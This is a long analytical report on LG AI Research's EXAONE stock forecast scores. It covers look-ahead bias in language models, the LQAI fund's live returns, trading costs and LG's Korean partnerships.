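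The usual training methods do little to prevent this, because they measure the error for each stock separately. Suppose stock A returns 2 percent and stock B returns 0. One model forecasts 3.5 percent for A and 1.5 percent for B, and another forecasts 0.5 percent for A and 1.5 percent for B. Every forecast is wrong by 1.5 percentage points, so the two models have the same squared error, but only the first ranks A above B. Wan and colleagues surveyed the training methods of 18 time-series models and found none that scored the ranking of a whole group of stocks.

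They then trained the same small model in three ways. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the forecasts across stocks, divided by the spread of actual returns.

| What the training rewarded | Spread of forecasts | Correlation with actual returns |
|---|---|---|
| Low squared error | 0.03 | 0.046 |
| Correct order | 25 | 0.124 |
| Both | 1.8 | 0.126 |

Rewarding the model for ranking stocks in the right order nearly tripled the correlation, so the data contained information that ordinary training had failed to use. Rewarding order alone made the forecasts far too large. That would matter little for a product like LG's, because a score from 1 to 100 does not indicate the size of the expected move.

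The collapse largely disappeared when the researchers forecast trading volume for the same stocks, and the correlation rose to 0.53. Volume is much easier to predict than returns, as are most of the series in GIFT-Eval, the benchmark on which EXAONE Forecast came first. Simple models typically explained 56 percent of the variation in the GIFT-Eval data, but only 0.4 percent in hourly stock returns.

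There is no evidence that LG's forecasts collapse, but a customer could not see a collapse directly from the scores. If LG turns forecasts into scores by ranking them, a stock with a forecast gain of 0.9 percent could score 95 while one with a forecast gain of 0.7 percent scored 40. Unstable scores would be a clue. Since consecutive four-week forecasts share 19 of their 20 days, a stock should not drop from 95 to 40 overnight without important news. If many stocks had such drops on quiet days, the differences between their scores would probably be mostly noise.

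### What language models get from the news

*DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of language models, each trained only on text written before a certain date. The researchers used these and similar models to judge sentiment, meaning how favourable a text is, and chose stocks accordingly. Although the models' training text contained no information about later events, portfolios based on the two best models had Sharpe ratios of 3.2 and 3.4, which few real funds achieve. Language models therefore seem able to extract useful information about returns from text.

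Much of this research looks only one day ahead. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), researchers had a language model judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company. Each step towards a more favourable judgement was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher the next day.

That is a large effect for one day but a small one over four weeks. If the stock gained 0.21 points on the first day and nothing more after that, the chance that it is up after four weeks would rise by only about 0.8 percentage points, because four-week returns have a standard deviation of 11 points. LG's customers might not receive the full gain, because part of the reaction to evening news occurs before the market opens. Language models would help LG much only if the news affected prices for weeks, or if the models found information in company filings that prices reflect more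 slowly.

Researchers working with longer documents have often forecast something other than share prices. The same work on look-ahead bias includes a test in which a model used transcripts of earnings calls, where executives discuss results with investors, to predict a company's investment spending two quarters later. Managers largely control that spending and may have said what they plan, but they do not control the share price.

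Language models seem less suited to forecasting from past returns. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns* (2024), ChatGPT ranked stocks based on their returns over the previous 12 or 24 weeks. It tended to extrapolate recent movements and gave the most weight to the latest ones. Chronos made a similar mistake with short histories. This is another reason to leave the numerical forecast to a specialised model, as LG appears to do.

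The modern research began in 2023, when Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang tested whether ChatGPT could forecast next-day stock returns from news headlines. They used headlines published after its training data ended. Many later studies were less careful to avoid testing on news from the training period.

### When a model has seen the outcome

Researchers can avoid look-ahead bias in a conventional model by deleting later data, but this is hard to do with a language model, whose training text may describe years of events after the forecast date.

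Nvidia's share price more than tripled in 2023 as demand for AI chips surged. Suppose a researcher asks a language model for a forecast based on a January 2023 article about Nvidia. If the model's training text runs to 2024, it includes thousands of articles about what happened next. The model might predict a rise because of those articles, even if the January article contained nothing useful. Hindsight can also bias a forecast indirectly. When the model summarises the day's news, it may include a paragraph about AI chips and omit one about weak sales of gaming chips, because later articles made the first topic important. A separate time-series model that used the summary would then benefit from hindsight, although its own data included no later prices.

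Telling a model to ignore what happened later does not remove that information from its parameters. Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa examined such instructions in 2024, when they used Meta's Llama 2 to identify companies' future risks from earnings calls, according to CXO Advisory's *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Model Training Data* (2024). *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), a paper on detecting when models recall such information, reports that they found evidence of look-ahead bias in financial tasks.

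*DatedGPT* estimates the size of the bias by comparing models trained only on text from before the test period with models of the same families that were also trained on text from that period.

| Model | Sharpe ratio without later text | Sharpe ratio with later text | Increase in average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT-instruct | 3.20 | 3.65 | 17% |
| PIT-4B | 3.37 | 3.52 | 10% |
| PIT-4B, a version trained to follow instructions | 0.86 | 1.46 | 64% |

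A fourth model, ChronoGPT, performed poorly and did not improve with later text. Removing hindsight left most of the return for the two strongest models, but hindsight accounted for more than a third of the final return for the weakest model in the table.

Other work suggests a larger correction. *MemGuard-Alpha* cites a testing framework called FINSABER, whose developers found that much of the apparent advantage of language models in investing disappeared once they controlled for look-ahead bias and survivorship bias, which results from leaving out companies that failed. Because FINSABER corrects for both, it does not show how much of the advantage was due to look-ahead bias alone.

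The amount of recall also depends on the task, so researchers need to measure it separately for each one. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* offers a test for individual cases. For each company and date, the researchers estimate how likely the language model is to know the outcome already, then check whether its forecasts are more accurate where that likelihood is high. If they are, recall is probably making them more accurate. The test does not require access to the training text, so LG could apply it to old scores without retraining anything.

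*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) tests for recall more directly, using currencies. The researcher asks the model what it remembers of past currency returns and builds a portfolio from the answers alone. This portfolio shows how much money recall alone would have made, and the real forecasts have to contain information beyond that recall. The study also compares GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 in the period after GPT-3.5's training text ends. If GPT-4o becomes much better than GPT-3.5 only in that period, its advantage may come from having read about those years.

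### How to keep hindsight out

The easiest remedy is to hide company names. A researcher can replace "Nvidia" with "Company A" in the article before the model reads it, and can remove product names and dates. But any model trained on a wide range of text can still recognise Nvidia from a description such as "the leading designer of graphics chips for data centres". Removing those details too would remove much of the information needed for a genuine forecast. Hiding names also doesn't prevent the model from using general hindsight, such as the fact that technology stocks fell in 2022.

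Historical tests are more reliable when they use models with strict cut-off dates. To test a method from 2020 to 2024, a researcher would use a model trained on text up to 2019 for the 2020 forecasts, a model trained on text up to 2020 for the 2021 forecasts, and so on. This requires training a new model for every year. The DatedGPT models each learned from about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), a small amount by current standards, so they are weaker than commercial models. Historical tests with them may therefore understate what a modern model could do with today's news.

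Time-series models are easier to retrain. Rahimikia and colleagues trained new ones for each of their 23 test years, using only earlier data. They could not do this for the released versions of Chronos and TimesFM, and they warn that the public data used to train those models may overlap with the test years. LG uses simulated training data for EXAONE Forecast, which is another way to avoid direct recall of prices.

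The most convincing remedy is to test a model on returns from after its training text ends. Text that ends in December 2024, for example, cannot contain the returns of 2025. These tests need no special models, and they also protect against developers unintentionally adjusting a method to fit the past. But they take time, because a year contains only about 13 separate four-week periods.

The numbers still need to be dated carefully. LSEG warns its customers about look-ahead bias and, as a remedy, sells Point-in-Time data, which records when each company figure became available to the market. However, such data would not remove anything a language model had memorized in training.

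### What the EXAONE models could have known

LG presented its first EXAONE model in December 2021. If the tested system used an EXAONE model, LG must have produced the scores for 2020 and most of 2021 afterwards. A later model could have been trained on more data from after those years. LG released EXAONE 3.0 in August 2024, EXAONE 3.5 in December 2024 and EXAONE 4.0 in July 2025.

LG released two later models too late for the published tests, which it described in 2025. The first, K-EXAONE, appeared in January 2026. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), which used K-EXAONE to simulate survey answers, lists the model's training cut-off as undisclosed. LG AI Research's model card for the successor, *K-EXAONE 2.0*, puts the cut-off in the second quarter of 2025. If the stock service now uses K-EXAONE 2.0, its current scores are safe from this kind of bias, because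 nobody has yet written about the outcomes. But scores recreated with that model for the first half of 2025 would have the same problem as those for the earlier years.

The version of EXAONE behind the published results is unknown. According to The Korea Times, LSEG's Arman Sahovic mentioned only the "EXAONE large language model" at the November 2025 presentation. A Weights & Biases customer story puts EXAONE 3.5 at the core of LG's forecasting, so that version is the most likely. In their research on oil prices and exchange rates, LG's scientists compared EXAONE 3.5 with other language models only on data from 2024, to avoid hindsight. This suggests they thought its training text contained little about that year. If so, the text could still have covered all of 2020 to 2023, which includes three of the four years in LG's hit-rate test.

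Overlap does not prove that information leaked into the scores. The language model may have had little influence on them, and EXAONE Forecast, if LG used it in the tests, had no real prices in its training data. LG could also have hidden company names or used older models for earlier dates. But LSEG's fact sheet describes no safeguard, and neither does LG AI Research's account of the tests, which is surprising because LG's scientists clearly know about the problem. S&P Global says it trains the models for its competing score only on data up to each historical date, tests them on what came next, and includes companies that failed.

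A small amount of recall would noticeably inflate the measured hit rate. Suppose that the system's true hit rate for high-scoring stocks is 52 percent, but that in a share *f* of cases the model correctly recalls that the stock rose. The measured hit rate is then 0.52 × (1 − *f*) + *f*, which reaches 57 percent when *f* is about 10 percent. If the model's recall is right only three times in four, *f* would have to be about 22 percent to produce the same result.

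*DatedGPT* suggests a milder effect. If hindsight had inflated LG's average return of 3.1 percent by 10 to 17 percent, as it did for the two strongest models in that study, the true figure would be 2.7 or 2.8 percent. The effect could be larger over four weeks, though, because articles are more likely to mention a share's bad month than a one-day fall.

LG could use results it already has to check whether recall of training data inflated its hit rate. If EXAONE 3.5 produced the scores, the 2024 hit rate should be nearly free of recall, and LG could compare it with the rate for 2021 to 2023. One year is too short for a precise answer, but a fall from 60 percent to 51 percent would be a warning. LG could also compare large and small companies. Recall should help most with companies that appear in many articles, whereas forecasting ability is usually greater for small ones. If the scores worked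 best for famous companies before 2024, recall would be a likely explanation.

### Is a 57 percent hit rate plausible?

LG's 57 percent isn't directly comparable with the 51 percent that Rahimikia and colleagues found, because LG's figure covers only stocks with scores from 81 to 100, while theirs covers all the stocks they tested. Any useful method should do better on the stocks it rates highest.

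Wan and colleagues give a formula that helps to put the two on the same scale. If forecasts and returns both follow bell curves centred on zero and have a correlation of *c*, the hit rate for all stocks is:

½ + arcsin(*c*)/π

A correlation of 0.05 gives a hit rate of 51.6 percent. Under the same assumptions, the correlation that LG would need for 57 percent of its highest-scoring stocks to rise depends on how many stocks are in that group, which LG has not published.

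| Share of stocks with scores of 81 to 100 | Correlation needed for a 57% hit rate in that group | Hit rate for all stocks | Share of the variation in returns explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.07 | 52.3% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 53.2% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 0.13 | 54.0% | 1.6% |

Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin write that models in studies of daily stock returns typically explain less than 1 percent of the variation. LG's result would therefore be ordinary if only 2 percent of stocks received such high scores, near the top of the typical range if 10 percent did, and unusually good if 20 percent did. Some models in the study of forecast collapse reached correlations of nearly 0.13, about as high as the 20 percent case requires, but they were predicting hourly returns.

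Because the horizons differ, the comparison could be off in either direction. Suppose a model's daily forecasts have a correlation of 0.04 with returns, which gives a hit rate of 51.3 percent. If each forecast remained equally valid for all of the next 20 days, the expected gain would be 20 times as large, but random movements would be only about 4.5 times (√20) as large. The correlation would rise to about 0.18 and the hit rate to nearly 56 percent, even for all stocks together. If the forecast were useful only on the first day, the correlation would fall to about 0.01 and the hit rate to 50.3 percent. Since daily returns tend to reverse, at least some of what the daily models detect must be short-lived.

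Few independent studies test what LG claims to do, which is forecast four weeks ahead for thousands of companies using both prices and text. The study with the closest forecast horizon found almost no gain for five very large companies, while Mai's monthly portfolios did well across the wider market. A hit rate of 57 percent among the highest-scoring stocks is therefore plausible without any hindsight, especially if the group is small and contains many small companies. But a modest amount of hindsight could also account for most of the advantage over a coin toss.

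## How have LG's stock forecasts done in live markets, and what would trading costs take?

The exchange-traded fund LQAI has invested real money using LG's forecasts since 7 November 2023, so hindsight cannot have improved its results. LQAI beat the S&P 500 in 2024 but trailed it in 2025, and finished the two years about two percentage points behind. It buys only large companies, whose shares are cheap to trade. LSEG's 2025 test portfolio of 20 stocks may have included much smaller companies, and trading costs could have wiped out much or all of its lead.

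### How LQAI chooses its stocks

The fund's full name is the LG QRAFT AI-Powered U.S. Large Cap Core ETF. According to MutualFunds.com, LG's models estimate how each large US stock will perform relative to the others over the next four weeks. The models include Bayesian neural networks, which give a range of possible outcomes with probabilities. LG ranks the stocks by the average of each range, picks the top 100, and weights them based partly on company size and volatility.

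The highest-ranked stock may not be the fund's largest holding. If LG expects one stock to beat the others by 2 points, give or take 15, and another to beat them by 1 point, give or take 5, the first ranks higher. But the fund might put more money into the second because it is less risky.

LG repeats the process every four weeks, and the holdings change a lot. The *LG QRAFT AI-Powered U.S. Large Cap Core ETF Semi-Annual Shareholder Report*, filed by the fund's legal entity, Exchange Listed Funds Trust, reports turnover of 339 percent for the six months to October 2024, which means the fund bought shares worth more than three times its average assets. There are about six and a half revisions in six months, so each one replaced about half the portfolio. Weiss Ratings reports turnover of 567 percent, which would be about 44 percent per revision if it covers a full year.

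Investors pay a fee of 0.75 percent a year, or $75 on a $10,000 investment, compared with about $9 for SPY. The fund pays brokerage costs on top of the fee, and its published returns are net of both.

LQAI had only $2.27 million in assets on 26 October 2026, according to ETF Central, after investors had withdrawn about $5 million in a year. At that size, its fee brings in about $17,000 a year. In June 2026, LQAI's adviser, Exchange Traded Concepts, announced that it would close QRFT, a fund that used Qraft's own AI instead of LG's. QRFT was about seven times as large as LQAI, at about $15.8 million according to Options Analysis Suite, so LQAI could easily close too.

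Accounts of the fund differ on how much people are involved. LG AI Research says the process needs no human intervention, and Weights & Biases says LG's system makes all the decisions. But according to the filing, Exchange Traded Concepts is responsible for managing the fund day to day, including its trades. In a description published by ETF Database, the data company FactSet says the adviser makes the final investment decisions. Both accounts can be true if the AI produces a complete portfolio and the adviser normally buys it. Neither LG nor Exchange Traded Concepts has said whether the adviser has ever changed LG's list.

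### Ahead in 2024, behind in 2025

The table compares total returns, including dividends, over the same dates. The first row comes from Exchange Listed Funds Trust's *Annual Report* (2024), and LQAI's calendar-year returns come from PortfoliosLab. The benchmark for 2024 is SPY, as reported by Weights & Biases. The other two rows use the S&P 500 index.

| Period | LQAI | Benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
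| 7 November 2023 to 30 April 2024 | 15.2% | 16.2% | −1.0 points |
| 2024 | 27.8% | 24.9% | +2.9 points |
| 2025 | 13.7% | 17.9% | −4.2 points |

An investor who put $10,000 into LQAI at the start of 2024 had about $14,530 at the end of 2025. The same amount would have grown to about $14,720 at the benchmark's returns. The difference almost exactly equals LQAI's fee, so LG's choice of stocks did about as well as the benchmark before the fee.

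LG AI Research reports a much better result for August 2024 to August 2025, when it says LQAI beat SPY by 6 percentage points. PortfoliosLab's monthly returns show that LQAI gained 20.5 percent from the end of August 2024 to the end of August 2025. The S&P 500 gained about 15.9 percent with dividends and 14.4 percent without. LQAI's lead was therefore between 4 and 5 points when the index's return includes dividends. LG's figure may be higher because it left dividends out of the benchmark's return or measured from other days in August.

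LQAI's whole lead over the index came from the last four months of 2024, when the fund gained 10.2 percent and the index gained less than 5. The fund was slightly behind from January to August 2025 and fell further behind in the rest of the year. LG's claim is roughly right for the 12 months it chose, but on its own it gives too favourable an impression of the fund.

LQAI also lost more than the S&P 500 when the market fell in early 2025. It fell 21.2 percent between 19 February and 8 April, while the index fell about 19 percent. In LG's historical test of the forecast scores, by contrast, the portfolio had smaller losses than the index.

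In 2026 LQAI moved far ahead of the S&P 500 and then lost much of its gain. By 1 June the fund was up 22.4 percent for the year, according to MutualFunds.com, while the index was up roughly 10 percent. The fund's gain had fallen to 17.2 percent by 26 October and 9.8 percent by 27 November, according to Trackinsight. The memory-chip makers Micron and Sandisk made up 12 percent of the fund at the end of August, so a few technology stocks may explain much of the swing. An undated Tickertape comparison, apparently from November 2026, lists one-year returns of 8.5 percent for LQAI and 9.7 percent for each of two S&P 500 funds.

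PortfoliosLab calculates that LQAI has an alpha of 1.36 percent a year. Alpha is the return left over after allowing for how strongly a fund moves with the market. PortfoliosLab seems to include dividends in the fund's return but not in the S&P 500's. The index pays a little over 1 percent a year in dividends, so a consistent comparison would leave an alpha close to zero.

LQAI's record is still too short to rule out some skill. According to PortfoliosLab, the market's movements explain 90 percent of the variation in the fund's daily returns. ETF Central puts its volatility over the past year at 18.9 percent, so the part unrelated to the market has a standard deviation of about √0.1 × 18.9, or 6 points a year. After three years, the fund's average lead or lag has a standard error of 6/√3, or about 3.5 points a year. LQAI's results are what we would expect from a fund with no skill, but they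 would not be surprising if it had a true advantage of 2 or 3 points a year.

### Why LQAI is only indirect evidence

LQAI and the forecast scores share a developer, a four-week horizon and, according to LG, the same underlying company-analysis system. But LQAI's models compare large companies with one another, whereas the scores forecast whether each of more than 5,000 stocks will rise or fall. A model could be good at one task and poor at the other.

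The fund's design also hides much of any skill the forecasts have. It holds 100 stocks and puts more money into larger companies, so its holdings always overlap heavily with the index. In October 2024, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple made up 21 percent of LQAI, close to their share of the S&P 500. Even if LG had been right about most of the 50 smallest holdings, the fund's return would hardly have changed.

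Large companies are also the hardest test for AI forecasts, which worked better for small ones in the study by Rahimikia and colleagues. LG's scores could therefore still be useful for small stocks, despite LQAI's ordinary record. That record is stronger evidence against LG's methods giving a large advantage across the whole market.

### LG's result in the M6 competition

LG AI Research's other live result is a "top placement" that it reports from the M6 competition in 2022. LG does not give its rank or say which part of the competition it means. M6 ran until early 2023 and gave prizes for individual quarters as well as for the whole contest, so the placement may cover only a few months.

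*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest. More than 160 teams made forecasts for 50 large US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds over 12 four-week rounds. Each team gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in the top fifth of the 100, the second fifth, and so on. Each team also submitted a portfolio, which the organisers judged by its return relative to its risk. The teams submitted everything in advance, which ruled out look-ahead bias.

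Fewer than a third of the teams did better than the simplest possible forecast, which gives every asset a 20 percent chance of landing in each fifth. Fewer than a third had a better portfolio than one with equal amounts in all 100 assets. The organisers concluded that it was very difficult to beat the market consistently. They found only a limited connection between the teams' forecasts and their investment decisions, so good forecasters did not necessarily have good portfolios.

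M6 resembles LG's stock service more than most forecasting contests do, because it had the same four-week horizon and used real prices. A high placing over the full 12 rounds would be real evidence of skill. But a single quarter has only three rounds, so luck could easily put an unskilled team near the top of such a large field. The contest left out small companies and trading costs.

### What would trading cost the 20-stock portfolio?

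A trader pays in three ways. The first is commission, which is now often small. The second is the spread between the highest price that buyers offer and the lowest price that sellers accept. If buyers offer $1.99 for a share and sellers ask $2.01, someone who buys and immediately sells loses 2 cents, or about 1 percent. The third is price impact, because someone who places a large order uses up the cheapest shares on offer and pays more for the rest.

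LSEG did not account for any of the three in its portfolio, and it does not publish the portfolio's turnover. LQAI replaces about half its holdings at each revision, even though a stock can stay in the fund by remaining among the best 100 large companies. To stay in LSEG's portfolio, a stock had to remain in the top 20 of about 5,000, so a small change in its score could push it out. Monthly turnover of 80 percent, or 16 of the 20 stocks, is therefore a reasonable assumption.

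If selling one stock and buying another costs 1 percent, replacing 80 percent of the portfolio each month costs 0.8 percent of its value, or about 9.6 percentage points a year. The final return falls by more than this because money lost to costs early in the year cannot grow later. The table shows the portfolio's 2025 return after different trading costs, with the same turnover throughout.

| Cost of replacing one stock with another | Portfolio's return after costs | Lead over SPY |
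|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 20.6 points |
| 0.1% | 35.6% | 19.3 points |
| 0.5% | 30.5% | 14.1 points |
| 1% | 24.3% | 8.0 points |
| 2% | 12.8% | −3.5 points |

Trading costs of about 1.7 percent would erase the lead. Costs for a portfolio of large companies would be well below that, since their spreads are often only a few hundredths of a percent. Costs could easily exceed 1.7 percent for nano-caps, especially if many of the shares trade at only a dollar or two, where a spread of a few cents is several percent of the price.

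Estimates of what professional investors pay vary widely. In *Trading Costs*, Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz (2018) studied $1.7 trillion of real trades by a large investment manager and found costs about a tenth as high as earlier research had suggested. But that manager could spread its orders over time and adjust its portfolios to avoid expensive trades, while LSEG's simple rule requires buying the 20 highest-scoring stocks. In *A Taxonomy of Anomalies and Their Trading Costs*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2016) studied many known stock-picking strategies and found that most with monthly turnover below 50 percent could still make money after trading costs if investors took care to limit those costs, but few with higher turnover could.

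### How much money could follow the scores?

Price impact grows with the size of the investor. A fund that splits $100 million equally among 20 stocks would need $5 million of each. If a small company's shares trade $200,000 a day, the fund would have to buy every share traded for 25 days, and the forecast covers only 20. Funds usually try to keep their purchases to a small fraction of daily trading to avoid moving the price. At 10 percent, the purchase would take 250 trading days, or about a year.

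A common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of the cost. If an investor buys an amount *Q* of a stock that normally trades an amount *V* each day, and the stock's daily standard deviation is σ, the price impact is approximately:

σ × √(*Q*/*V*)

Bessembinder's monthly standard deviation of 18.1 percent for individual stocks corresponds to about 4 percent a day. If such a stock trades $2 million a day, buying $50,000 of it would cost about 4 × √0.025, or 0.6 percent. Buying $500,000 would cost about 2 percent, and selling it would cost a similar amount.

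The next table uses this rule to estimate how large a fund could become before price impact alone wiped out the portfolio's 2025 lead. It again assumes 20 equal holdings and 80 percent monthly turnover.

| Daily trading in each stock | Daily standard deviation | Fund size at which the lead disappears |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 4% | about $180,000 |
| $2 million | 4% | about $1.8 million |
| $50 million | 3% | about $80 million |
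| $1 billion | 2% | about $3.5 billion |

These limits are very rough. If the true impact were half what the rule predicts, each fund could be four times as large, and if it were double, only a quarter as large. Spreads would lower all the limits. But the rows differ so much that the conclusion does not depend on the exact numbers. A private investor might be able to follow high scores for very small companies, but a pension fund could not.

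A large fund could reduce trading costs by holding 200 stocks instead of 20, or by limiting itself to shares that trade at least $50 million a day. But the top 200 stocks have lower scores on average than the top 20, and a fund that excludes small companies gives up the part of the market where forecasts seem to work best. If it holds only the largest companies, it becomes more like LQAI.

If LSEG published the typical daily trading volume of the 20 stocks in its 2025 result and how many of them it replaced each month, customers could estimate their own trading costs.

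### Do forecasts stop working when many people use them?

The calculations so far treat each fund as the only one trading on the scores. In practice, customers compete for the same shares. If a $10 share is likely to be worth $10.31 in four weeks, the first customer to buy can expect to gain 3.1 percent. Once other customers push the price to $10.20, the next buyer can expect only 1.1 percent.

This buying could make the scores look more accurate. If LG measures each return from the previous day's closing price, a rise caused by customers' orders counts as a correct forecast, even though few customers could have bought at that price. The price may later fall back as customers sell.

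McLean and Pontiff (2016) measured how published research affects such opportunities in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* They examined 97 characteristics, such as momentum, that academic papers had linked to future stock returns. For each one, they compared portfolio returns during the period the original paper covered, between the end of that period and publication, and after publication.

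Returns were 26 percent lower than in the original studies during the middle period, when few investors could have read the research. This suggests some of the original results were partly luck. After publication, returns were 58 percent lower than in the original studies. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further decline to investors who learned about the characteristics and traded on them.

In LG's historical test, the highest-scoring stocks beat the long-run monthly average for US stocks by about 2 percentage points. The same 26 percent decline would reduce that advantage to about 1.5 points, and the 58 percent decline would reduce it to about 0.8. Replacing 80 percent of the portfolio each month, at a cost of 1 percent of the amount replaced, would take another 0.8 points, or about all that remains after the larger decline.

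LG's scores may lose less of their predictive power than published formulas do, because LG keeps its method secret. Competitors can copy a formula from an academic paper, but customers who see only LG's scores cannot easily work out how to produce them. LG can also update its models when a pattern stops working. But customers can make the same trades without knowing the method, and competitors have access to much of the same news and price data, so they may find similar patterns without seeing the scores.

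A signal can also last because it is expensive to trade on. McLean and Pontiff found that returns after publication remained higher for portfolios concentrated in stocks that were risky or hard to trade. If a mispriced nano-cap offers a gain of 2 percent but costs 3 percent to trade, professional investors don't trade it, and the mispricing persists. The forecast would stay accurate for years, but customers could not profit by trading on it. It could still help someone who had to buy or sell the stock anyway decide when to do so.

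Combining many weak signals, as an AI system can, may also help. In *Zeroing in on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, Chen and Velikov (2023) accounted for spreads, the decline in returns after publication, and the lower trading costs of recent decades. The average known signal then earned only about 0.04 percent a month, but several ways of combining signals earned about 0.5 percent, before price impact.

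Slow signals are more likely to stay profitable after trading costs, because investors who act on them trade less. A four-week forecast is slow compared with the one-day forecasts in much of the research, but it still produces high turnover if a fund always holds the current top 20. Novy-Marx and Velikov found that the most effective remedy was to set a stricter standard for buying a stock than for keeping it. For example, a fund might buy at a score of 95 and sell only when the score fell below 70. If this cut monthly turnover from 80 to 40 percent, the annual cost at 1 percent per replacement would fall from 9.6 percentage points to 4.8. The fund would then own many stocks with scores in the 70s and 80s, and LG has not published separate returns for those.

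## Who uses the scores, and who is responsible when they are wrong?

Institutions that buy the scores from LSEG can estimate trading costs and test the forecasts before relying on them. In 2026, LG AI Research signed three agreements to extend its financial AI to private investors, Korean stocks and South Korea's public pension fund. It has not shown that everything it has announced is in operation.

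| Partner and date | What the agreement covers | What was operating by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kiwoom Securities and LSEG, 13 April | Scores and simplified commentary on Kiwoom's trading platform, new AI tools for managing savings, joint marketing | Unclear, with no launch announcement |
| KOSCOM, 7 July | Scores for Korean stocks, for sale in Korea and abroad | Daily analysis appears to be running, but no customers are known |
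| National Pension Service, 11 September | AI for the pension fund, starting with exchange rates | No finished service announced |

### Has Kiwoom's service opened?

Asia Business Daily's headline in April called the Kiwoom service "commercialized", but the article described only plans. Digital Today also described a future service, in which the three companies would provide scores and commentary "in an easy-to-understand format".

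Five months later, 박 reported that Kiwoom's services use EXAONE-BI, which is the only published sign that the service is operating. 박 does not specify which services, so those could be a trial or a tool for Kiwoom's own staff. The safest conclusion is that Kiwoom has agreed to offer the scores but may not have opened them to customers yet.

Kiwoom has launched other AI features with no known link to the scores, so a customer who reads AI analysis in its app may not be reading LG's. An AI search that accepts questions in everyday language opened in the app on 2 October, according to 김 (2026), in *키움증권, 대화형 통합 'AI 검색' 출시*. Kiwoom also has an investment chatbot, which uses technology from another Korean company, Thinkpool, according to 손 (2026), in *키움·토스證 AI 투자정보 확대 경쟁…정확도 지수 신뢰할만할까*.

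In 2020 the broker Kiwoom also signed a contract for a service that rated the attractiveness of 5,000 US-listed companies, using ten years of financial statements, valuations and analysts' estimates. Yoo reports in *DataHero Provides US Stock Analysis Service 'WallgaHero' to Kiwoom Securities* that the service's developer also cited tests on past returns. LG's product would add a four-week forecast and a written explanation.

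### Korean stocks and the pension fund

KOSCOM supplies Korean trading data, company filings and economic figures, and LG AI Research runs the models. The partners plan to sell the results through KOSCOM in Korea and LSEG abroad. ZDNet Korea wrote in September that the partners had introduced the service on 7 July, the day they signed the agreement. But 황 reported on 7 July that they still planned to build it. Both reports could be partly right, because LG AI Research said it had already adapted EXAONE-BI to the Korean market.

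A model that works on US stocks may not work on Korean ones. Lee Dong-hyun, a manager at KOSCOM, said at the September event that the analysis must account for Korean corporate governance, industry rules, filings and local news. For example, a merger between two companies in the same family-controlled group can benefit the family at the expense of small shareholders, even if the business reasons sound good. LG has not published accuracy figures for its Korean scores.

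The National Pension Service manages about 1,400 trillion won, or roughly $1 trillion. It has signed a memorandum of understanding with LG, and their first project is to forecast exchange rates, not stocks. LG plans to combine economic indicators, news and brokers' research with the fund's own data. Exchange rates matter to the fund because its dollar assets lose value in won when the dollar falls. The partners hope to use AI later to research investments and make investment decisions.

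This project is closer to LG's published research than the stock scores are, because LG's scientists tested their AIR method on exchange rates. But the pension fund has not agreed to use the stock scores, so its interest is little evidence of their quality.

None of the companies has disclosed how many customers the scores have or how much revenue they bring in. Lee Hwa-young of LG said in September that many global investors had recognised the laboratory's financial AI, but did not name any. 황 reported the same month that LG would not give a sales target for its industrial AI.

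### What a 92 means to a fund and to a private investor

A quantitative fund, which chooses investments by formula, might give the forecast score a small weight among many signals. LSEG suggests this use in its fact sheet. Suppose a fund gives equal weight to ten signals, measured in standard deviations above or below the average stock. If the scores are evenly spread and the fund converts them to a bell curve, a 92 is about 1.4 standard deviations above average. If the other nine signals average 0.3 below, the combined result is:

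0.1 × 1.4 + 0.9 × (−0.3) = −0.13

The fund would hold less of this stock than usual, or none, despite its high score. It could also check how earlier scores of 92 turned out and reduce the weight if they did badly.

A private investor who sees 92 out of 100 on a phone, above a persuasive paragraph, may read it as an exam mark and a reason to buy. They may also put a much larger share of their money into one stock than a fund would. The table shows the risk if LG's historical results are accurate and continue. It uses the average four-week return of 3.1 percent for high-scoring stocks and the earlier estimates of each stock's standard deviation (17.6 points) and the correlation between stocks (0.16). It assumes that returns follow a bell curve and that trading is free.

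| High-scoring stocks held in equal amounts | Chance of a loss over four weeks | Chance of losing more than 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 23% |
| 5 | 38% | 10% |
| 20 | 35% | 5% |
| 200 | 33% | 3% |

Korean investors in US stocks also take on currency risk. A gain of 3.1 percent in dollars disappears if the dollar falls by 3 percent against the won.

Professional investors usually have colleagues who can question a forecast. According to *한은 "자산운용, AI 도입 필수···거버넌스 갖춰야* (문, 2026), a handbook from the Bank of Korea and the World Bank describes investment institutions' staff moving from routine tasks to interpreting and checking AI output and making the final decision. A private investor has to do all of that alone. Kiwoom could help by showing, next to each score, how often stocks with similar scores have risen since the launch.

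### How do private investors respond to AI recommendations?

There appears to be no study of private investors who use the forecast scores. Korean brokers mostly publish figures on how popular their AI services are. *AI 서비스 늘리는 증권사···투자정보 넘어 업무 효율화까지* (이, 2026) reports more than 50 million views for KB Securities' AI briefing and a weekly user return rate of 57 percent for Toss Securities' AI Signal, which explains price moves. These figures do not show whether customers made better decisions.

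*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied customers of an Indian broker who used an automated tool to plan their whole portfolio. Customers who had held fewer than five stocks diversified more and did better. Those who had held more than ten traded more, but their average performance did not improve. The forecast scores are less likely to improve diversification, because a stock's score does not depend on what else the customer owns.

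A more relevant danger is that a list of the day's highest forecast scores could set off a rush to buy those stocks. Customers who bought after the price had jumped could lose money even if the original forecast was good. In *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, Barber, Huang, Odean and Schwarz (2022) found that users of the US trading app Robinhood often bought whatever was attracting attention. The app's design contributed to this, for example by listing the day's biggest movers. The stocks users bought most heavily each day had an average abnormal return (the return after allowing for market movements) of −4.7 percent over the next 20 trading days.

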